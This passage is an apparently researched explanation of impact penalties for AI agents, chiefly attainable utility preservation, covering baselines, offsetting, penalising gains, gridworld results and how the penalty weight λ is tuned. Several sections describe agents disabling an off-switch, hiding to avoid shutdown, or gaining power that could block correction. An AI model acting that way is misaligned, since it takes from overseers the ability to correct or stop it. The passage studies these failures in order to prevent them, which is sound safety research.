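Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers can choose the measure of change separately from the baseline. They compare three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

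AUP uses the stepwise baseline because a badly chosen baseline can give an agent harmful incentives that it wouldn't have without a penalty.

The starting-state baseline gives an agent in the sushi world a reason to interfere. Once the person has eaten the dish, the agent can never again reach a state with the dish on the belt, and this baseline counts that as a loss. The agent can avoid the loss by taking the dish off the belt, which adds no time. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent removed the dish under both relative reachability and attainable utility when they used the starting-state baseline. It didn't do so under either measure with the inaction or stepwise baseline, because the person also eats the dish in the comparison world.

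However, the inaction baseline can lead the agent to undo its own achievement, as Leike and colleagues warned. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. In their example, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. Suppose the penalty is 2 for every step on which the vase is intact but would have been broken if the agent had never acted, and 15 such steps remain. Leaving the vase safe then brings a total penalty of 30. The agent already has its reward for the rescue, so it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break.

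With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty of 2 only once, when it takes the vase off. On the next step, the comparison world also has a safe vase, so leaving the vase alone adds no penalty. With this baseline, the agent avoided offsetting under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested. With the inaction baseline, it reliably avoided offsetting only under undiscounted measures that counted only losses. These measures don't penalise taking the vase off, because the agent could put it back, so there is no penalty to offset.

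Turner and colleagues describe the assumption behind each baseline. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world is already arranged as people want it. The inaction baseline assumes that people and other processes would put the world in order without the agent. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep responding to what the agent does.

### What doing nothing leaves out

The stepwise baseline can miss effects that take time. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the first action, the agent could still take the vase off, so its attainable utilities have hardly changed. It can then stand still while the vase breaks, because it is never penalized for standing still.

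One remedy is to imagine the agent doing nothing for several steps before measuring what it could achieve. In the 2019 paper, the agents with a model of the world compare a future in which they take the action and then do nothing until step 9 with one in which they do nothing throughout. The vase is broken only in the first future, so the agent is now penalized for putting it on the belt. An effect that appears after step 9 would still go unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by comparing the two futures at every later step and giving more distant steps less weight.

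The stepwise baseline also discourages repairs. Once the vase is on the belt, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so taking it off again counts as a change. If the penalty covers gains as well as losses, the agent is penalized once for putting the vase in danger and again for saving it.

In some situations, doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where the car will crash if the agent stops steering. Spilling coffee in the car would have no penalty, because the crash would spill it anyway. Steering would have a large penalty, at least if the agent counts gains, because it makes the future very different from a crash. They suggest comparing the action with a better default, such as following the road, but say that such a default is hard to define without reference to a particular task.

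Designers in a specific field may be able to choose such a default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted harm rate from the outcome of each action. It measures harm against a reference action, which the designer can fix or take from a baseline policy. In medicine, for example, the reference action could be standard treatment instead of no treatment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses a 2021 proposal by Kosoy in which the baseline is an agent that always delegates to a human. Kosoy's baseline sets a standard for how well an agent should perform, whereas AUP uses a baseline only to measure change.

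### Why gains also count

AUP penalises an agent for becoming more capable as well as less capable, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. If AUP also counted only losses, the delivery robot's penalty would fall from 4.1 to 3.6 for the shortcut and from 0.9 to 0.5 for the detour.

The penalty uses an absolute value to keep the agent correctable. Suppose an agent expects someone to switch it off unless it hides. It could achieve nothing after a shutdown, so hiding raises its attainable utility for almost every reward. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage hiding, but the absolute value does because it penalises gains too. The penalty also applies when an agent switches itself off if it would otherwise have stayed on.

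Krakovna and colleagues also see a drawback to penalizing gains, which can make it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want. In their off-switch tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gains left it alone.

In the 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues also tried removing the absolute value, so that gains and losses cancel in the average. In Options and Damage, this produced the same policies as ordinary AUP. In the delivery example, though, the shortcut gains 1 under A and loses 7.2 under B, an average change of −3.1. Subtracting that negative number would give the robot a bonus for breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the baseline and deciding how to count gains remains "more of an art than a science".

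### Five gridworlds

The 2019 paper tests these choices in five small worlds. Options and Damage, with the crate and the pacing person, test for ordinary side effects. The other three test for different failures:

- In Correction, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. The agent can't reach the goal without doing so, so the best outcome is to leave the switch alone and fail the task.
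- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by moving a vase off a conveyor belt. It shouldn't put the vase back.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person. The agent should reach the goal without stopping the pallet.

The Standard agent is an ordinary Q-learner with no penalty. Model-free AUP learns only from experience and compares actions one step ahead. The main AUP agent and the remaining variants have a perfect model of the world and look nine steps ahead. The last three variants in the table each change one feature of the main agent. Relative reachability uses the inaction baseline and counts only losses.

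| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
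| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Every agent with a penalty avoids the side effects in Options and Damage. Standard causes both, but it passes Offset and Interference because it has no penalty to reduce. The failures in those two worlds come from the baselines, as expected. The agent with the inaction baseline rescues the vase in Offset and then puts it back, and the agent with the starting-state baseline stops the pallet in Interference.

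Model-free AUP fails Correction because it measures the penalty over a single step, which is too short. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now seems to change little. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an auxiliary reward that gives 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. At γ = 0.996, the one-step penalty for disabling the switch is at most 1, but it would be about 250 if the agent measured the difference between running forever and being off. To look further ahead in this world, the agent needs a model good enough to predict a shutdown.

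The two research groups got different results with the starting-state baseline in Correction. The agent failed in the 2019 paper, but Krakovna and colleagues report that their agent left the switch alone with every penalty they tested using that baseline. The penalty weight, λ, may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 and found that the agent would leave the switch alone if λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 300 in each world and kept the one with the best hidden performance score. Their results therefore show that a suitable weight exists, but a designer who couldn't see the hidden score might not find it.

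AUP did better than relative reachability in Correction and Offset, but the two agents differed in several ways. Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's advantage to using the stepwise baseline and counting gains, and they expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it did the same. Krakovna and colleagues provide some support for this, since relative reachability and attainable utility both did well with the stepwise baseline in all three worlds where they tried it. The evidence for the stepwise baseline is therefore stronger than the evidence for measuring attainable utility instead of reachability.

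## Where the penalty agrees with option value and where it does not

Researchers proposed impact penalties before anyone had stated exactly which decision problem the penalties should solve. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe relative reachability and attainable utility as somewhat ad hoc rewards that work well in gridworlds. The delayed specification game gives a standard for judging AUP because the game's solution is also a reward minus a penalty.

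### Turning the game into a penalty

If the human speaks with probability p at each step, the best prefix policy maximises R′. In full, it maximises the expected value of

Σ γ′^i × [(1 − p) × R̄(s_i) + p × V̄(s_i)], where γ′ = (1 − p)γ.

Four steps turn this total into a reward minus a penalty:

1. Choose any policy as a baseline, such as taking the no-op at every step from the start. Call the state it would have reached at step i the baseline state.
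2. At each step, subtract p times the expected attainable utility of the baseline state. The assistant's choices don't affect this amount, so every policy's total falls equally.
3. Combine the two attainable utilities, which gives (1 − p) × R̄(s_i) − p × [V̄(baseline state) − V̄(s_i)].
4. Divide by 1 − p, which is positive and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The result is

R_M(s_i) = R̄(s_i) − (p/(1 − p)) × [expected V̄(baseline state) − V̄(s_i)].

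According to Proposition 3.3 in the 2022 paper by Turner and colleagues, the assistant should maximise mean reward minus a weighted loss of expected attainable utility. The weight is about 0.05 if p is 0.05, 1 if p is 0.5, and 19 if p is 0.95.

The delivery example with rewards on states illustrates this, with even odds, γ = 0.9, p = 0.95 and a baseline that waits forever. The starting state has an expected attainable utility of 9, so a robot that waits matches the baseline and its R_M is 0 at every step. If the robot takes the detour, its mean reward and expected attainable utility at step 1 are both about 8.89, so its R_M is 8.89 − 19 × 0.11, or about 6.78. From step 2 onwards it can earn no more reward, while the baseline robot's expected attainable utility is still 9, so its R_M is −171 at every step. With γ′ = 0.045, these later losses total −0.363 after discounting. The detour is therefore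 worth 0.045 × 6.78 − 0.363 = −0.058, so the robot should wait, which is also the better choice under R′.

A different baseline would change these totals but not their order. Even one that broke the vase immediately would raise both by the same amount. The baseline makes the solution look like a penalty, but it doesn't affect what the assistant should do.

### The two formulas compared

AUP has the same outline, but almost every part is different.

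| | Delayed specification game | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | Mean reward under the prior | Proxy reward |
| Abilities measured for | Possible true rewards, weighted by probability | Auxiliary rewards, weighted equally |
| Gains in ability | Earn a bonus and can cancel losses | Add to the penalty |
| Baseline | Any fixed policy, run from the start | The no-op in place of the latest action |
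| Weight | p/(1 − p) | λ, which the designer chooses |
| Discount factor | (1 − p)γ | γ |

Turner and colleagues treat the proxy reward as a stand-in for the mean reward. This is reasonable if designers write down an average of what the human might want, but a designer who forgot about the vase has written down reward A. At even odds, the mean return is 5 for the shortcut and 8 for the detour, so the detour scores higher in the game before anything is subtracted. With A as the proxy, the returns are 10 and 8, so only the penalty can keep the assistant from breaking the vase.

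Designers could also treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did in 2017 with inverse reward design. Krakovna and colleagues explain that an agent using this method considers other reward functions that fit the proxy in the training environment, and then acts cautiously. They object that the agent avoids beneficial new situations as well as harmful ones.

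The prior also affects which changes count as losses. If the probability of A is 0.95, taking the shortcut instead of waiting changes expected attainable utility by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 7.2 = +0.59, so the shortcut counts as a gain in the game. AUP's penalty remains 4.1, so at λ = 1 the robot still takes the detour, which returns 8, even though the shortcut has an expected return of 9.5.

This insensitivity can also be useful, because a prior may be as hard to specify as a reward function. Turner and colleagues suggest existing penalties produce policies for the game that are reasonably insensitive to the prior, but they say this needs more theoretical work.

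The two formulas are closest when an action only destroys abilities. Suppose the auxiliary rewards are A and B and the odds are even. If the robot drops the parcel down a lift shaft, it loses 9 under A and 7.2 under B compared with waiting. The game's loss and AUP's penalty are then both 8.1 before weighting. They differ when at least one reward becomes easier to achieve.

The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a general way to describe the difference. If d is the loss of value for one reward, a penalty can average any function f(d) over the rewards. The game uses d itself, AUP uses |d|, and a decrease-only penalty uses max(d, 0). Since |d| = 2 × max(d, 0) − d, the AUP penalty is twice the decrease-only penalty, minus the game's loss. For the shortcut, the AUP penalty is 2 × 3.6 − 3.1 = 4.1.

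### Unlocking a storeroom

Now suppose the delivery robot has a fourth action, unlocking a storeroom that holds a trolley and leads to a clear corridor. The robot can then deliver the parcel for a return of 12 under either reward, after accounting for the time spent unlocking the door. The robot can unlock the door only at this step, so the other actions keep their values.

The table compares each action with waiting, at even odds and before multiplying by any weight. A negative number in the last three columns means a bonus.

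| Action | Change under A | Change under B | Game's loss | AUP penalty | Decrease-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | +1 | −7.2 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Detour | −1 | +0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlock | +3 | +4.8 | −3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |

An assistant that averages Q-values unlocks the storeroom whatever its prior, because 12 is higher than any other return. AUP gives unlocking a penalty of 3.9, almost as much as the 4.1 for breaking the vase. A decrease-only penalty is zero for unlocking.

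The gain from the storeroom doesn't depend on learning, because the same corridor is best under both rewards. The robot would earn 12 even if the human never spoke, so the quasi-option value is zero. But expected attainable utility includes every gain in ability, whether it comes from keeping options open or from acquiring better ones. AUP therefore conflicts with the broader objective of being able to help, as well as with option value in the narrow sense.

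With A as the proxy and λ = 1, the penalty is just large enough to change the robot's choice. Unlocking and then delivering returns 12, but the penalty subtracts 3.9 for unlocking and another 1.2, after discounting, for delivering instead of waiting at the next step. This leaves 6.9, slightly less than the 7.1 for the detour. The robot therefore leaves the storeroom locked and gives up 4 points, whichever reward is true. With a decrease-only penalty, it unlocks the door.

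The one-step comparison also makes the penalty depend on how long the opportunity lasts. If the robot could unlock the door at any time, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 under both rewards. The penalty for unlocking now would then be 1.2, while the penalty for the shortcut would rise to 5.8. AUP therefore penalizes taking a brief opportunity more than taking one that will still be available at the next step.

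### Reasons for penalising gains

Turner and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that penalising gains seems confusing at first, since nobody minds an agent becoming better at pursuing the correct reward. They penalise gains anyway because an agent might hide to avoid shutdown.

Turner's earlier post *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) distinguishes two ways that acting can differ from doing nothing. Some actions have an opportunity cost because they restrict the outcomes the agent can still reach. Others are instrumentally convergent, meaning they help with a wide range of goals, as gaining money or computing power would. On this view, the storeroom looks suspicious because it helps under both rewards.

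The delayed specification game can't represent this concern, because the human's message always arrives and the assistant can't influence when. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in a world shared with people, an assistant might use its power to prevent correction, or might travel too far away for people to reach it easily. If the storeroom contained a device for blocking the human's messages, the game's formula would still count only what the robot could achieve with it.

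However, a penalty on gains also discourages useful preparation. A household assistant might charge its battery, learn the layout of a building or fetch a tool. Each action could raise its attainable utility for many auxiliary rewards, and the penalty doesn't depend on whether people would welcome the gain. Getting a trolley would incur the same penalty as getting a master key if both changed the auxiliary values by the same amount.

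In the five gridworlds, penalising gains made a difference only in the off-switch test, so protecting the crate or the pacing person didn't require it.

Some later work again counts only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but averages only the negative changes in Q-values, because the penalty is meant for actions that harm the environment.

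A decrease-only penalty also follows from a stated decision problem. With a baseline, the future-task bonus of Krakovna and colleagues gives credit of min(V, V′) for each task in a deterministic world, where V is the agent's value for the task and V′ is the baseline agent's. The shortfall from full credit is

V′ − min(V, V′) = max(V′ − V, 0),

which is the loss that relative reachability counts. Applied to the storeroom, this rule would neither reward nor penalise the gain, and the robot would unlock the door only if that helped with its present task. However, this derivation addresses interference and not shutdown.

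### Comparing with the start or with the last step

In the game, the baseline adds the same amount to every policy's total. AUP compares each action with a no-op in the agent's current state, which depends on the agent's earlier actions, so AUP's baseline can change which policy is best.

A permanent loss also counts at every later step in the game, but AUP counts it only at the step when the agent causes it. In the worked example, if the detour's loss counted only at step 1, with the same weight of 19, the detour would be worth 0.045 × 6.78 = 0.305 instead of −0.058, and the robot would deliver immediately.

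The difference grows when the human is slow to speak. Suppose p = 0.05, γ = 0.996, and an action permanently lowers expected attainable utility by L. In the game, the agent loses about 0.053L at every later step until the human speaks, for a discounted total of about 0.93L. A stepwise penalty that used the same weight only once would subtract 0.053L. A designer therefore can't convert the game into AUP just by setting λ to p/(1 − p).

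Krakovna and colleagues argue for a baseline in which the agent has done nothing from the start. In their example, an agent opens the door of a house to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. AUP can penalise the agent for opening the door if it predicts what will happen during several steps of inaction, but the agent receives this penalty whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to prevent the damage. Under the baseline from the start, the door was never opened and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

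When Daniel Filan put this example to Turner on AXRP, Turner said that the stepwise baseline, which is meant to allow for people's responses to the agent, doesn't distinguish a person's response from the wind. He didn't know of a clean way to avoid this problem and keep the baseline's benefits. Filan pointed out that the agent should offset the harm from opening the door but not the good it was built to do. For example, an agent that cures cancer shouldn't then kill as many people as the disease would have.

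The game can handle both cases if the prior gives enough weight to the vase and the patients. Expected attainable utility is higher with the door closed and the vase intact, so the assistant has reason to close the door. It is also higher if the patients survive, so the assistant has no reason to reverse the cure. AUP has to rely more on its baseline because its auxiliary rewards may not reflect whether a change is good.

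In the same interview, Turner described a world without a no-op, a branching tree in which the agent always moves forward and every move rules out some future paths. The game still works there because any policy can serve as its baseline. For AUP, Turner suggested using a default policy that maximises power for a uniform distribution over goals, if the environment is limited enough that gaining power is harmless.

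In the delivery example, that default would unlock the storeroom. Compared with unlocking, waiting loses an average of 3.9, the detour 4 and the shortcut 7. Because the baseline already includes the gains, every change from it is a loss, so AUP, a decrease-only penalty and the game at even odds all rank the actions in the same order. But Turner said he wouldn't use this default in the real world, where maximising power would mean accumulating resources. He also expected it to fail in the sushi world, because an agent that maximises its power would prefer to keep the sushi from falling off the belt.

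### AUP never waits to learn

The AUP formula has no term for the chance that someone will reveal the true reward, and it doesn't evaluate plans that depend on what that person might say. So in the delivery example, an AUP robot never waits a step and then delivers. If delivering now has a positive return after the penalty, delivering one step later has only 0.9 times that return. If the return is negative, the robot does best to stand still forever. Raising λ can stop the robot from delivering but can't make it wait for an answer.

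A robot that maximises expected reward in the game waits if the answer is likely to come soon. The AUP robot with λ = 1 takes the detour even if the human is certain to speak at the next step. Compared with waiting, it loses 0.1 at even odds and 0.64 if the probability of A is 0.8.

Designers can still interrupt an AUP agent and give it a new reward function, and AUP may have preserved the abilities that the new reward requires. But the agent behaves the same way whether that correction is about to come or never will.

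### Scoring AUP by the game's standard

Turner and colleagues state that they have not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to the game. They encourage others to prove conditions under which AUP solves it, or to improve AUP so that it does. In the meantime, they tested how well AUP does if the agent learns the true reward R at step 10 of a 20-step episode. The agent's score is

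R(s_0) + γR(s_1) + … + γ^9 R(s_9) + γ^10 V_R(s_10).

The score counts the reward the agent collects before the correction and the most it could achieve afterwards. The researchers compared an AUP agent with a plain agent that followed an optimal policy for the proxy reward. They used the Options and Damage gridworlds, which are small enough to calculate the attainable utilities exactly.

The AUP agent used λ = 0.01, γ = 0.996 and 20 auxiliary rewards, each with a random number between 0 and 1 for every state. Because an agent can keep collecting reward at the goal, Turner and colleagues multiplied the proxy reward by 1 − γ, or 0.004, to keep it from outweighing the penalty. They then scored both agents on true rewards that neither agent had seen:

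- 1,000 random reward functions, again with a number between 0 and 1 for every state.
- The intended reward, which gives 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect.
- The negation of the intended reward, which favours causing the side effect and staying away from the goal.

The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the plain agent's.

| True reward | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
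| Random: share of draws in which AUP did better | 78.0% | 49.3% |
| Random: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Intended reward | 472 | 495 |
| Negation of intended reward | −2 | −20 |

As Turner and colleagues say, the large differences for the intended reward are unsurprising because they designed AUP for these cases. At γ = 0.996, a penalty of 2 at every step forever adds up to −500 after discounting, so the differences are close to the total penalty for a permanent side effect.

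Under the negated reward, the AUP agent does slightly worse than the plain agent because it has gone without the reward for the side effect during the first ten steps. But it can still cause the side effect after the correction, whereas the plain agent can't undo the one it has already caused. This asymmetry is the usual argument for keeping options open. In Damage, AUP would have the higher expected score if the intended reward had a probability above about 4 per cent and its negation had the rest. In Options, the threshold is about 0.4 per cent.

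The random rewards mainly measure how much the agent can still achieve at step 10. Every state has a mean reward of 0.5, so neither agent has an advantage on average in the first ten steps. After that, an agent that can reach more states is more likely to find one with a high reward. The highest of 15 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages about 0.94, and the highest of 150 averages about 0.99. Ignoring travel time, staying in the best of 150 states instead of the best of 15 is worth about 14 extra points at γ = 0.996. A mean advantage of 15.59 is therefore plausible in Options, where the agent can reach many more arrangements if the crate is not in a corner.

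In Damage, the AUP agent did better in about half of the draws, and its mean advantage of 1.22 is tiny compared with a maximum score of 250. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two worlds differ. One possible reason is that the pacing person keeps changing the state, whereas an agent that has removed the person by bumping into them can stay in a single high-reward state forever. An agent that hasn't removed the person can still do so later if the revealed reward favours it, so it loses little by waiting. It gains only when the reward favours states with the person present. This would fit the pattern Turner and colleagues report, a median near zero with some large gains.

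The comparison favours AUP in two ways. The auxiliary rewards and the random true rewards come from the same distribution, so the penalty measures roughly the abilities that the test rewards. The plain agent also ignores future abilities. Turner and colleagues didn't include an agent that followed the best prefix policy for the game, so the scores don't show how much AUP loses by using a different formula. Neither world contains anything like the storeroom, so the experiment doesn't test the main disagreement over gains.

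Turner and colleagues also tried AUP without the absolute value. This signed variant penalises gains in ability and rewards losses, which is the opposite of the game's formula. In the delivery example, it still penalises unlocking the storeroom by 3.9. With A as the proxy and λ = 1, its bonus for lost ability makes the shortcut worth 13.1 and the detour only 8.1, so the robot breaks the vase.

This makes it hard to explain why the signed variant matched ordinary AUP's policies in the gridworlds. If the mean difference of 15.59 in Options reflects what an agent loses by cornering the crate, the signed variant should give a bonus of about 0.16 for doing so at λ = 0.01. Reaching the goal one step later loses the agent at most 0.004, and the route that corners the crate is also shorter, so the signed agent should have had two reasons to push the crate into the corner. Turner and colleagues report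 the matching policies without explaining them, so the result is weak evidence that the absolute value can be removed safely.

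## How the penalty weight changes behaviour

The AUP robot in the delivery example takes the detour at λ = 1, but it can choose differently at other weights. Its proxy reward is 10 for the shortcut and 8 for the detour, and the penalties before weighting are 4.1 and 0.9. The reward after the penalty is therefore 10 − 4.1λ for the shortcut, 8 − 0.9λ for the detour and 0 for doing nothing.

| λ | Shortcut | Detour | Nothing | What the robot does |
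|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 0.5 | 7.95 | 7.55 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 0 | Detour |
| 5 | −10.5 | 3.5 | 0 | Detour |
| 10 | −31 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

The robot takes the shortcut if the penalty weight λ is below 0.625, takes the detour if λ is between 0.625 and about 8.9, and does nothing if λ is higher. If the human wants the vase intact, a weight that is too high is as bad as one that is too low, since a broken vase and an undelivered parcel both return 0. If the human cares only about speed, the shortcut returns 10, the detour returns 8, and doing nothing returns 0.

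### Where the thresholds come from

The shortcut earns 2 more reward than the detour and has 3.2 more penalty, so the robot switches from the detour to the shortcut when λ falls below 2/3.2 = 0.625. The ratio of the shortcut's total reward to its total penalty, about 2.4, doesn't affect this switch. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), which Turner posted under his forum name, proves the general rule that a plan with more reward and more impact becomes the better one when λ falls below the extra reward divided by the extra impact.

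The post illustrates this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four. The round pays $11.25 an hour overall, but only $8.33 for each of the three extra hours. Someone who values their time at $10 an hour should therefore mow the lawn.

The threshold for inaction compares each action with doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove that an agent choosing one action at a time always picks the baseline action once λ reaches

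λ̄ = the largest value, over all states and actions, of (reward gained over the baseline) / (penalty).

If no action earns more than the baseline, λ̄ is 0. In the delivery example, the ratios are 10/4.1, or about 2.4, for the shortcut and 8/0.9, or about 8.9, for the detour, so λ̄ is about 8.9. As the weight rises, the robot gives up the gentler action last, which is how a penalty should work. But the threshold exists only if every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty, because no weight can stop the robot from taking an action that changes none of the auxiliary values.

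### The same weight on different scales

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the penalty. The 2019 version of AUP sums the changes for the two auxiliary rewards instead of averaging them, which gives 8.2 for the shortcut and 1.8 for the detour. It then divides these sums by its scaling term of 16.2. The scaled penalties are about 0.51 and 0.11, so the thresholds become about 5.1 and 72. At λ = 1, the robot takes the detour if the scaling term is left out, but breaks the vase if it is included.

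The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the proxy reward. Turner and colleagues prove that if a designer multiplies the proxy reward by a positive number, multiplying λ by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. If the deliveries earned proxy rewards of 100 and 80 and the auxiliary rewards stayed the same, the unscaled thresholds would be 6.25 and 89.

Comparing published values of λ requires accounting for the scale of the reward. In the 2022 test of AUP against the delayed specification game, Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.01, while the default in the 2019 paper was 0.67. But they also multiplied the proxy by 0.004, so the agent behaved as it would have with the original proxy and λ = 2.5. Even 2.5 and 0.67 are not directly comparable, because the two papers also differ in whether they scale the penalty and whether reaching the goal ends the episode.

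### The weight as a chance of correction

In the delayed specification game, the weight on lost attainable utility is p/(1 − p), where p is the chance at each step that the human reveals the reward. The weight is 0.11 when p is 0.1 and 1 when p is 0.5. Turner and colleagues say this helps explain the role of λ in AUP. The sooner a correction is likely to come, the more an agent should care about being able to act on it.

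On this reading, the robot's two thresholds correspond to p = 0.38 and p = 0.90. However, p/(1 − p) doesn't give the right λ for AUP. At p = 0.1, even odds and γ = 0.9, the best policy in the game is the detour, with an expected return of 8. An AUP robot with the corresponding λ of 0.11 takes the shortcut, which has an expected return of 5, because its proxy omits the vase and the penalty weight is too small to make up for that.

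The upper threshold seems to fit better, but only by coincidence. The AUP robot stops delivering at about p = 0.89, and a robot in the game should also wait if p is above 0.89. With γ = 0.996, however, a robot in the game should wait if p is above 0.032, while the AUP robot still stops delivering only at about 0.89.

The conversion fails partly because the game counts a lasting loss at every step until the human speaks, whereas AUP counts it once. The right λ also depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards. If a designer multiplies those rewards by 10, the unscaled penalty needs a λ one tenth as large, even though the human's chance of speaking hasn't changed.

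The 2022 experiment doesn't use the conversion either. The correction came at step 10. If one treats 10 as the average wait, this suggests p = 0.1 and a weight of 0.11, which matches neither 0.01 nor the equivalent 2.5.

The 2019 paper loosely interprets λ as the designer's belief about how badly the proxy might be misspecified. In the game, that belief belongs in the prior, and p describes only when the correction comes. A designer who uses λ for both is representing two separate quantities with one number, even though a proxy could be almost certainly right and easy to correct, or probably wrong and hard to correct.

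### Varying the weight in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues varied λ for the model-free AUP agent in their five gridworlds. In Options, the agent pushed the crate into the corner when λ was small, because the penalty no longer outweighed the advantage of the shorter route. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal in any of the worlds that have one.

The threshold is exactly 1 because of the scaling term. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can earn no more auxiliary reward. The total change therefore equals what it could have earned after a no-op, which is also the scaling term. Dividing the change by the scaling term gives a penalty of 1, so the AUP reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. This holds for any set of positive auxiliary rewards, which is why randomly drawn rewards in different worlds gave the same threshold.

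A weight of 0.67 therefore leaves the agent with a third of its reward for reaching the goal, which is enough for it to finish the task in Options by the longer route. But in Correction, the model-free agent leaves the off-switch alone only if λ is above 1, which is too high for it to reach the goal in Options. The main AUP agent reaches the goal in Options and accepts shutdown in Correction at 0.67, because its penalty covers enough future steps to include the shutdown.

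### Starting high and lowering the weight

Based on the sweep, Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer start with λ high enough that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. This should reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. In the delivery example, a designer who starts at 100 and halves λ each time sees no activity until λ = 6.25, when the robot takes the detour and the designer can stop.

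The step size matters because a designer who starts the penalty weight at 200 and repeatedly divides it by 20 goes from 10, where the robot does nothing, to 0.5, where it breaks the vase. But smaller steps don't remove the main objection that a harmful plan may become worthwhile before a useful harmless one does.

Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives the shortcut a reward of 40, while the auxiliary rewards and therefore the penalties stay the same. The shortcut is then better than the detour at every λ below 10, and better than doing nothing at every λ below about 9.8. As the designer lowers the weight, the robot's first action is to break the vase. No weight makes it take the detour, so a different step size would not have prevented this.

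TurnTrout asks what would rule this out, and answers with a condition on the gap between reasonable and catastrophic plans. The post uses R = 1/λ, so lowering λ means raising R. In the post's example, the proxy scores every plan between 0 and 1, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan worth considering, and the best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 more than the worst. If we set the largest impact of these reasonable plans to 1, the argument runs as follows:

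1. A catastrophe scores at most 1 and has an impact of at least 10, so it can't beat doing nothing until λ is below 0.1.
2. The best reasonable plan has an impact of at most 1. Once λ is below 0.3, its advantage over any plan that scores no more than the worst reasonable one is greater than its penalty.
3. Between 0.3 and 0.1, the agent therefore does something useful and not catastrophic.

The designer can cross this range safely by never reducing λ by more than a factor of three in one step. The condition requires the designer to know roughly how high a catastrophe would score on the chosen impact measure, and TurnTrout accepts that this judgement will be informal. The designer doesn't need a list of every available plan.

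The starting value of R also matters, because the condition guarantees only a ratio. A team that starts at R = 1 might already allow a catastrophe. TurnTrout suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. The first increase halves λ, the second reduces it by a third, and each later increase reduces it by a smaller fraction.

In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson imagines a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000. A weighted penalty would allow it, so he prefers a fixed limit on impact. TurnTrout replies that utility is bounded between 0 and 1, which rules out such a plan. The argument above depends heavily on the proxy being bounded. In the delivery example, if the proxy can't exceed 10, a plan with a penalty of 4.1 can't become worthwhile until λ is below about 2.4, however badly the designer has misjudged it.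 That guarantee would not hold if the proxy could reach 40 or 10^1000.

A fixed limit on the total penalty can also cause harm that a weight avoids. TurnTrout proves that every plan that is best at some weight is also best at some limit, but the reverse is false. For example, unlocking the storeroom and then delivering returns 12 with a total penalty of 5.1. As λ falls, the robot switches from doing nothing to the detour at about 8.9, then to the storeroom at about 0.95, and never takes the shortcut. But with a limit between 4.1 and 5.1, the storeroom plan exceeds the limit and the shortcut is the remaining plan with the highest return, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase.

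Someone has to judge whether each new behaviour is acceptable before going further. If the agent's first action is irreversible, the designer learns too late that the penalty weight was too low.

### Adjusting the weight during use

A weight that works in testing may fail when circumstances change, so Overman and Bayati let λ vary while the agent is in use. They also replace the auxiliary Q-functions with "overseers", which can be anything that scores actions numerically, such as smaller language models. As in AUP, the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's scores for an action and for a baseline action. The agent takes the candidate action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty, and chooses the baseline if there is a tie.

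After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing bad happened. The designer sets a target α for the average loss and a step size η, and the weight changes by the rule

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η × (loss − α).

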